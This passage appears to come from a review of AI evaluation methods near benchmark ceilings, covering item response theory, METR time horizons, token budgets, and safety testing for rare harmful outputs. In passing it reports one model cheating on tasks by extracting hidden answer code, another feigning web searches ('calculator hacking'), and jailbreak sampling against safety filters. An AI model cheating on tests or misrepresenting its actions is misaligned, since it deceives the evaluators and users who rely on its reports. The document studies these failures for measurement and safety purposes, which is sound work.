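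Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended this to tasks with continuous scores, such as translation and summarisation. They kept the usual curve for the expected score, μ, and set the variance of a score to k × μ(1 − μ), where k measures how noisy the scoring is. Items with expected scores near 0 or 1 therefore provide little information, just as in a pass/fail test.

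Their procedure also determines which system to test next. It stops testing a pair once it has established their order with 95% confidence and spends the remaining budget on close pairs, giving priority to whichever system is cheaper to run. If the budget runs out first, it can report a tie.

In tests that ranked four models at a time, the procedure used 2% of the full testing budget and reached a rank correlation of 0.75 with the full test's ranking, which means it put about seven pairs in eight in the right order. Randomly chosen items reached 0.62 on the same budget, or about four pairs in five. When the procedure assigned high confidence to the order of a pair, that order was right 99% of the time.

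Many models must first take the whole test to establish how hard its items are. Balkır and colleagues estimate that adaptive testing produces a net saving after about 70 later evaluations. An adaptive test also measures systems less precisely when they are well above its hardest items. A system three logits above those items passes them 95% of the time, and each result is only about a fifth as informative as one from a well-matched item.

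Another approach gives every system the same items but more credit for the hard ones. *EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calculates difficulty and ability together, so that a question counts as hard if able models fail it, and a model counts as able if it passes hard questions. The method reordered many closely ranked models. It also ranked Qwen2-0.5B, with 20.2% accuracy, above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, with 30.5%, because Qwen passed 5.5% of the hard questions and DeepSeek only 2.4%.

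That result is a reason for caution. A question with a wrong answer key looks very hard because able models fail it, and a weak model that gives the same wrong answer gets extra credit. Lucky guesses on hard questions also count for more. Balkır and colleagues reduce this risk by removing items on which weaker models outscore stronger ones. This check is worth making before giving any item extra weight.

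### When a system passes every item

None of these methods can pinpoint the ability of a system that passes every item, because a perfect score gives only a lower limit on ability. For a test of 100 items, all of difficulty zero, that limit is about 3.5 logits, since a less able system would have under a 5% chance of passing them all.

Bayesian methods do give a finite estimate, but its upper end comes from the analyst's assumptions. If the analyst treats all abilities up to 10 logits as equally likely beforehand, the 90% credible interval runs from 4.7 to 9.8, with a median of 7.5. Raising the limit to 20 logits, with the same answers from the system, gives an interval from 5.6 to 19.3 and a median of 12.6.

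The same problem arises in the ECI. Its statistical model can't accept a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters it as 99.9%. With ARC-AGI's slope, that corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.99% would correspond to 44 points. To keep such choices from determining an AI model's value, Epoch includes only AI models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

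A few harder items can pin down a system's ability more precisely than many additional easy ones. Passing 1,000 items of difficulty zero instead of 100 would raise the lower limit on the system's ability from about 3.5 to 5.8 logits and still leave no upper limit. If the system instead took ten items with a difficulty of 7 and passed five of them, its estimated ability would be 7, with a standard error of about 0.6.

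## Continuous proxies: answer probability, task length and compute

Harder items take time to write, and few tasks have a running time that a tester can grade. Testers can also use a continuous proxy, a quantity that changes smoothly as systems improve, such as the probability a system gives to the right answer, the length of the tasks it can complete, or the compute it needs to complete them.

### How an exact-match rule distorts steady progress

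Suppose a test accepts only answers that match the stored one exactly, and every answer is ten tokens long. If a system gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing is p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Log-odds per token | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 35% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 99% |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 99.9% |

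Each step down the table improves the log-odds by about the same amount, but the pass rate rises by 35 points, then 56, then 9, then 1. Someone who saw only the pass rates would think there had been a breakthrough and that progress had then stalled.

Where the apparent breakthrough occurs depends on answer length. If each answer were 100 tokens long, the same systems would pass 0%, 0%, 37%, 90% and 99% of the time, so the steepest rise would come one row later.

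Switching to per-token accuracy would remove the jump in the middle but not the compression at the top. A proxy for near-perfect systems has to be smooth and distinguish systems near its limit. The per-token error rate does this if the tester compares ratios, because it falls by a factor of ten in each of the last three steps.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have argued about this distortion since 2022, mostly over the jump in the middle. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

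Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of measure. They gave GPT-3 family models of different sizes arithmetic problems, such as multiplying two-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy stayed low and then rose sharply in the largest models. When they counted how many tokens of each answer would have to change to make it correct, performance improved gradually with size.

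The experiments show that a jump in exact-match scores is not enough evidence of a jump in ability. However, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that some jumps persist under a smoother measure. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size, they trained models from hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's starting weights. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

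Zhao and colleagues tested whether exact-match scoring had created the two clusters by rescoring each answer with the model's largest loss on any single token, which falls smoothly as the model gives the right token more probability. The clusters remained. As the models grew, the share that succeeded mostly rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would probably see a sudden breakthrough, at a size that depended partly on luck.

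They found the same pattern on MMLU with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They reset its final layers with 80 different seeds and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, some copies scored near 0% and the others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The same clusters also appeared in a continuous measure of loss. However, the low-scoring copies had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, which is a much narrower skill than academic knowledge.

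Neither side tested systems near the ceiling, but Schaeffer and colleagues' argument still applies there, because a threshold can hide a gain as easily as exaggerate one. The second result is a reason for caution with smooth proxies, since one of two systems may have a skill that the other lacks altogether. It also means that if each developer trained only one model, a difference between the two models is weak evidence about their training methods.

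### Scoring the probability of the right answer

If p is the probability a system gives to the right answer, its log-loss on that item is −ln p. On a question with two options, its Brier score is (1 − p)². Lower is better for both, and a system that is certain of the right answer (p = 1) scores zero.

Suppose system A gives 70% to the option it chooses and system B gives 99%:

| | System A, 70% confident | System B, 99% confident |
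|---|---|---|
| Log-loss if the choice is right | 0.357 | 0.010 |
| Brier score if the choice is right | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| Log-loss if the choice is wrong | 1.20 | 4.61 |
| Brier score if the choice is wrong | 0.49 | 0.98 |

If both choose correctly, they tie under pass/fail scoring, but B scores better on both of these measures. The last two rows show why B can't improve its long-run average by overstating its confidence. Both measures are proper scoring rules, so a system gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right.

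The two rules can still rank systems differently. Suppose A and B are each right on 90% of questions, and each reports a fixed confidence throughout. A has the better average log-loss (0.44 versus 0.47) because it is less sure of its mistakes, but B has the better Brier score (0.098 versus 0.13). The tester therefore has to choose the rule before seeing the results. Log-loss suits uses where a confident mistake is disastrous, since its penalty has no upper limit.

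That feature also makes log-loss fragile near the ceiling. Suppose a system assigns 99% probability to the answer marked correct on each of 999 items, but only 0.01% on one more. That one item adds nearly as much to the total loss as the other 999 together. If its answer key is wrong, the system is penalized for being confidently correct. A tester should therefore check the key on the items with the largest losses before comparing averages.

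Some developers don't let outsiders see answer probabilities. A tester can ask a system how confident it is, but its stated confidence may differ from the probability it gives the answer. Running the system repeatedly and counting its successes avoids this problem, but it takes roughly 1,000 runs of each system on an item to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 99% and 99.9%.

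Answer probabilities may also not be comparable between models that were trained differently. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to follow instructions and reward it for good answers. This can push its probabilities towards 0 or 1 without making its answers more accurate.

On long tasks, the probability a model assigns to one stored answer is only weakly related to success. Two working programs can have almost no text in common, and an agent that makes a mistake at one step can notice and fix it later. The p¹⁰ formula doesn't account for either possibility, so long tasks need a proxy that applies to the task as a whole.

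### METR's time horizon

METR measures task length by the time a task takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent works, and agents typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

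ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time, α reflects the agent's ability and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is item response theory with human time as the measure of difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index can combine many more tests because it doesn't need human times, but a score of 166 is harder to interpret than "eight hours".

Suppose β is 0.69, so that each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours then has odds of 2 to 1 on four-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on two-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is two hours. A second agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed on 67% of eight-hour tasks. On five-minute tasks, the two agents would succeed 99.0% and 99.5% of the time, a difference of only half a percentage point even though the second agent's time horizon is twice as long.

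A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average, and the chance on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, although they would be more relevant to anyone who needs a dependable system. In the example, the first agent's 99% horizon would be about five minutes. Measuring it would take many more very short tasks, on which it is hard to time people reliably. If faulty tasks capped success at 98%, a 99% success rate would be out of reach at any task length. Estimating much rarer failures from the curve, as a safety tester might want to, would depend even more on its exact shape.

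### When agents outgrow the longest tasks

A time horizon has no maximum, but the longest tasks in a test suite limit the horizons it can measure. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The following month, METR called the larger suite "nearly saturated" in a progress report.

Short tasks are little help once agents reach this level. With the curve in the example, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would pass a four-minute task 99.6% of the time, and the result would be about 1/60 as informative as that of a 16-hour task. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to the news site The Decoder. Even an agent with a 55% chance of passing each would pass all five about one time in twenty.

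The estimates have become correspondingly imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. She still took the result seriously as a sign of fast progress, because her median forecast in January had been 24 hours by the end of the year.

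Choices in the analysis also matter more at the top of the scale. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that keeps statistical estimates from becoming extreme. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. Since May, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview, added that month, was the first model with a measurement in this range.

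METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR followed its usual practice of counting these runs as failures, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours. Neither figure is clearly right, because cheating doesn't demonstrate the intended skill, but a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. The first figure is below Mythos Preview's estimate of at least 16 hours, and the second is far above it. According to The Decoder, METR did not believe that Sol was far ahead of the best existing models.

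Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe model capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Adding longer tasks would fix this, but each human attempt at a 40-hour task takes an expert a working week. Until such tasks exist, a horizon well above 16 hours is mostly an extrapolation, so comparing two such horizons is a poor way to rank systems.

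### How well human time predicts success

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They compared several curves by hiding part of the data, predicting the hidden passes and failures, and grading the predictions with proper scoring rules, including log-loss and the Brier score. The time a task takes humans was a good predictor of how hard it is for AI, but the relationship is uneven.

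Difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Beyond that, it rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute time horizon to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. A curve that allowed for this flat stretch predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line.

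They also found that predictions improved when all systems shared one value of the slope β. A shared slope makes systems easier to compare as well, because their order is the same at every success rate. With separate slopes, system A can have the longer 50% horizon and system B the longer 80% horizon. However, a shared slope can hide a real difference in consistency.

The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that people typically attempted each task about four times, and that METR had to use an expert's estimate for 29% of tasks. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor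 of 2.3 in either direction.

If every human time were wrong by the same factor, the ratio between two systems' horizons would not change, so comparisons between systems are more reliable than the horizons in hours. The estimated time for horizons to double also changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. However, if METR used stronger experts for the harder tasks, the error would vary with task length, and the published data don't allow a test of that.

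These results concern METR's own tasks, which are self-contained, have clear success criteria and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR compares the human completion times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

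Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between such tests and real work by comparing 80% horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. The inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. The exact ratios are doubtful, because Naam converted index values into horizons instead of using direct measurements, and the companies' tasks are not METR's. The direction of the gap agrees with METR's findings and with the results of Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks. A buyer can use time horizons to choose which agents to try, but an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do an employee's day of work.

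### Success as a function of compute

A time horizon also depends on how long the agent is allowed to keep trying. Most tests stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, and a run that reaches the limit counts as a failure even if the agent was close to a solution.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised these limits for six models on five benchmarks. They recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first produced a correct answer. The share of runs that had succeeded by each point gives a curve of success against compute. The table shows how much the models gained on average when the limit rose beyond the upper end of its usual range:

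| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | New limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, levelled off early. FrontierMath scores did not, but that result rests on only 12 problems. Compute may still matter in coding despite the small gains there, because the usual limits on compute are already high. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that performance on the two coding benchmarks rose by about 25% between one million and ten million tokens.

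The testing behind these curves was generous, since a run could submit up to 999 answers and counted as a success if any was correct. In half of the runs, the system learned after each submission whether it was right. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A programmer with good software tests can supply similar feedback, but users can't if they are asking a question because they don't know the answer.

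Counting the best of several attempts can also compress the differences between systems. If system A solves a task 50% of the time and system B 80%, A has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, and B has a 99.97% chance. Counting a task as solved only if all five attempts succeed gives 3% and 33%. For systems with success rates of 99% and 99.9%, this stricter rule gives 95.1% and 99.5%, which widens the gap between them. Real attempts at the same task are rarely independent, which makes both effects smaller.

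Token limits affect long tasks most. AISI recorded the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. This minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time a human would need for the task. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's cybersecurity suite only when they had at least ten million tokens. Models needed at least 30 million to complete a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

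A low token limit therefore shortens the measured time horizon. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the leading models' 80% horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The higher limit also made the trend across the past year's models about 60% steeper, enough to shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

AISI had found earlier that extra tokens rarely helped older models, which lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors. Models since November 2025, however, could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. A token limit that made little difference to one generation's scores can therefore hide much of the next generation's improvement.

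### How a fixed budget can hide or create a difference

Suppose a tester runs three systems with two token limits:

| Token limit | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60% | 60% | 35% |
| 10 million | 65% | 85% | 85% |

With the lower limit, A and B tie because B runs out of tokens on the hard tasks it could otherwise solve. B and C differ by 25 points, but only because C needs more tokens to reach the same solutions. With the higher limit, A and B differ, while B and C tie. In TheoPhysEval, an output limit accounted for part of the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

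The right limit depends on the use. A company that runs an agent a million times a day may never pay for ten million tokens per task, so C is worse for its purposes. A government that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do should care more about the higher limit. If the curve is still rising at the highest limit tested, the final score is a lower bound on what the system can do.

McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement between model generations into three parts. Newer models solved more tasks in at least two of their attempts on all six benchmarks in this analysis. They solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on five benchmarks and with significantly fewer tokens on four. This breakdown also helps when two systems tie, because systems with the same success rate can differ in how many tasks they ever solve and how reliably they solve them. If A always solves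 half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while B solves every task half of the time, both score 50%, but B will often solve a failed task on another attempt, whereas A never will.

Lower token limits can also make a saturated test distinguish between agents again. If two agents both pass 99% of tasks with ten million tokens, the tester can compare how many tokens each needs to pass half of them, much as chess testers use time odds. This may not require new runs, because the records of the long runs show when each solution arrived. Reusing those records gives only an approximate comparison, since an agent that knew it had fewer tokens might work differently. The comparison also measures efficiency, not the hardest task an agent can solve.

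Tokens are an imperfect unit because models divide text into tokens differently and their prices per token differ, as they do on Terminal-Bench. A buyer should plot the curve against cost, while a tester interested in speed should plot it against time. Changing the axis can reverse the ranking of two agents, even though every pass and fail stays the same.

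## Safety tests: systems that rarely fail and danger tests they all pass

Safety tests can reach a ceiling in two ways. Some tests check whether a system behaves well, for example by refusing to help with a crime. Strong systems now do so almost every time, so their scores cluster near 100% and serious failures are too rare to show up. Other tests check whether a system has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a protected computer network. A developer can use a low score on these tests to argue that a system is too weak to be dangerous, but can no longer do so once every new system passes.

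### What a clean record rules out

If a system fails a fraction f of the time and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. No failures in 300 trials gives an upper bound of about 1%, which leaves room for very different systems:

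| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 trials | Chance of no failures in 3,000 trials | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | Almost 0% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 97% | 10 |

A system that fails once in 1,000 uses and one that fails once in 100,000 will usually both get through 300 trials without failing. For an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between them, a tester needs about 8,000 trials of each, because the exact test requires at least six failures from one system even when the other has none. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million trials without a failure.

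Safety tests are usually too small to catch rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues say that typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of requests, while deployed models answer billions a day. As *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, failures that are almost impossible to observe in testing will therefore still occur in public use.

### More trials, taken from real conversations

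Old conversations are one source of additional trials. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer OpenAI model write the next reply. Automated graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, the researchers compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

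Across three releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the simulation's accuracy, because misbehaviours vary widely in frequency and many rates hardly changed between models. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall. The simulation was more useful for rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it had a smaller error than the no-change assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

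The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers may be able to fix. The limit on sample size is harder to fix, because a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

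Outside testers don't have a developer's private conversations, but they can use public ones. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, so it is a weak guide when two models misbehave at similar rates.

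### Harder cases

Testers can also choose requests that are likely to cause failures. If system A fails on 10% of these requests and system B on 1%, about 100 of them will usually be enough to show a significant difference, instead of thousands of ordinary requests.

A system's failure rate on hard cases doesn't reliably indicate its failure rate in use, and the two may not even move in the same direction. OpenAI keeps a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues tested whether changes in models' scores on this set predicted which misbehaviours would become more or less common after release. Among the rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the scores predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, close to chance, while a simulation on ordinary conversations was correct in 92% of the same cases. A likely reason is that the hard prompts reflect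 the weaknesses of older models, and a new model may have different ones.

Hard cases are still necessary for judging how well a system withstands people who look for its weak points and try to make it fail, because a sample of ordinary conversations may contain few such attempts.

### Repeated attempts

If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one. That chance rises to 95% at a rate of 3% and to 99.4% at a rate of 5%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) illustrates the same calculation for these three rates.

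The assumption of independence matters because an average failure rate of 1% can describe two different systems. In one, every request fails 1% of the time, so repeating any request 100 times produces at least one failure 63% of the time. In the other, one request in 100 always fails and the rest never do, so repetition doesn't change the result. A test that collects one answer per request can't distinguish these systems. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends choosing the numbers of attempts before the test, reporting results for each number, and stating how similar the attempts were.

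Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. They first collected one answer per request, with the model always choosing the likeliest next token, and then 10,000 randomly varied answers:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
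|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave five harmful answers when they answered each request once. After 10,000 answers per request, they were ten points apart, more than the 95% margin of about seven points. Llama had fewer affected requests than Qwen at first, but more after about 1,000 answers per request.

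Repetition magnifies grading errors too. If an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests after giving 10,000 answers to each. The same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so such errors can't explain most of Llama's 74% unless the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much the grader can change the result. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of 50 requests and measured the share of requests with at least one success. The share was 100% under a rule that counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, 80% and 50% under two other graders, and about 42% under manual inspection. Results for two models are therefore not comparable if the graders differ, even if the requests and the number of attempts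 are the same.

Collecting 10,000 answers per request also takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of answers needed with importance sampling. They drew answers from an altered copy of each model that fails more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the copy. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't apply it to most commercial models.

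### Grading how bad a failure is

Angell and colleagues used the judge from StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests. It gives each answer one of five scores: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They counted any answer scoring at least 0.75 as harmful, which reduced the scale to pass/fail. Two systems that give harmful answers equally often therefore get the same failure rate, even if one system's harmful answers all score 0.75 and the other's all score 1.

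Averaging the scores keeps the difference, but four answers that score 0.25 then count as much as one that scores 1. Most people would rather a system gave four vague answers than one complete set of dangerous instructions. It is safest to report the share of answers that reach each level of severity.

StrongREJECT is still in use, but newer methods pay more attention to severity and frequency together. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them. Bloom (2025) measures how often a chosen behaviour occurs across generated scenarios and how severe it is. XGUARD (2026) grades the severity of unsafe responses.

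Their own method treats severity as a continuous quantity and estimates the probability of exceeding any given level. It splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose one prompt in ten produces an answer over 1,000 tokens long, one in ten of those produces over 2,000, and one in ten of those produces over 4,000. The chance of an answer over 4,000 tokens long is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. At each stage the procedure concentrates on the most severe cases so far, so it doesn't rely on a one-in-1,000 event turning up by chance. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations.

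Eshra and colleagues have so far applied this only to overlong and repetitive answers, which waste computing power but are easy to measure. A harm scale would need a judge that is reliable at every level. The prompts are also artificial, and the researchers describe the resulting probabilities as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

### Forecasting the worst case

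Each answer is either harmful or harmless, but the probability that a request produces a harmful answer is continuous, so a request can come close to causing a failure without causing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities from a small test to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be in a much larger deployment.

Their method relies on a pattern that extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts for many distributions. If p is the failure probability of the riskiest of n requests, −log p shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is 0.6:

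| Number of requests | −log₁₀ p | Failure probability of the riskiest request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1 in 63 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.08 | 1 in 12 | Forecast |

The forecast for 100,000 requests includes one that produces a harmful answer about 8% of the time, even though the tester may not have seen any harmful answers. Jones and colleagues convert each request's probability of a harmful answer, p, into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of their rarity.

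The main test used 100,000 generated requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It measured four Anthropic models on up to 1,000 requests and forecast the probability that the riskiest of up to 90,000 would elicit the information. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the figure was 86%.

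The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If 72% of them missed by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Underestimates, the more dangerous kind of error, made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

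Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the riskiest request would fail more than half the time.

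The method also assumes that the test contains the same kinds of requests as the deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts that WildChat had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

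A rare kind of request can cause such an underestimate. In another of their experiments, the most dangerous kind made up 0.32% of all requests. A test of 44 random requests has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, no formula for extending the line could predict the danger from the 44 scores.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest risk scores follow a straight line. In an artificial game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2. They acknowledge that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure, since the model might learn to reveal the password later in its reply. To check, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from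 each of several larger models in a hardened version of the game. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained one in none. This is good evidence that the training didn't just delay the leaks in this game, but they trained only models with up to eight billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues also use extreme value theory and report more accurate forecasts. They reworded 309 requests 25 times each, measured 30% of the versions and predicted the highest risk among the rest. They split the versions at random, so nearly every request appeared in both parts, which favoured the method. The test shows that the method can extrapolate to new wordings, but it is little evidence about new kinds of request.

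Choosing between forecasting methods requires a decision about how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. With a true rate q and an estimate p, one standard penalty is

q / p − ln(q / p) − 1

One way to score estimates of a failure rate gives a penalty of 1.4 to an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, which is a problem because methods that search for rare failures often find none. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a family of penalties that stay finite at zero and let the tester choose how heavily to penalize overestimates relative to underestimates. In the paper's experiments on very small models, this choice affected which of the two leading methods ranked first. A method that tended to overestimate won when underestimates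 were penalized heavily, and a less biased one usually won when the two errors were penalized about equally. Testers should therefore choose the penalty before they compare methods.

### Danger tests that no longer rule anything out

AI developers often test for a dangerous ability with a task that is easier than the real threat. A system that fails the easy task almost certainly can't do the hard one. A pass doesn't prove that the system is dangerous, but the developer can no longer use the test to argue that it is safe.

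Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February, includes tests against these thresholds. An online critique, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, describes how these tests could no longer rule out that a model had reached the thresholds. In one test of AI research ability, the threshold was a 100-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, which was also well above the 300-fold mark that Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work.

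The model scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* quotes Anthropic as writing that, in cybersecurity, "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". The Cybench score counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded, a rule that itself pushes scores towards the ceiling.

Harder tests restored the differences when Anthropic evaluated its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. The scores for that model come from *Overview: Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an online summary:

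| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | About 100% | 100% |
| CyberGym | About 67% | 83% |
| Exploiting flaws in the Firefox 147 browser | 15.2% | 84% |

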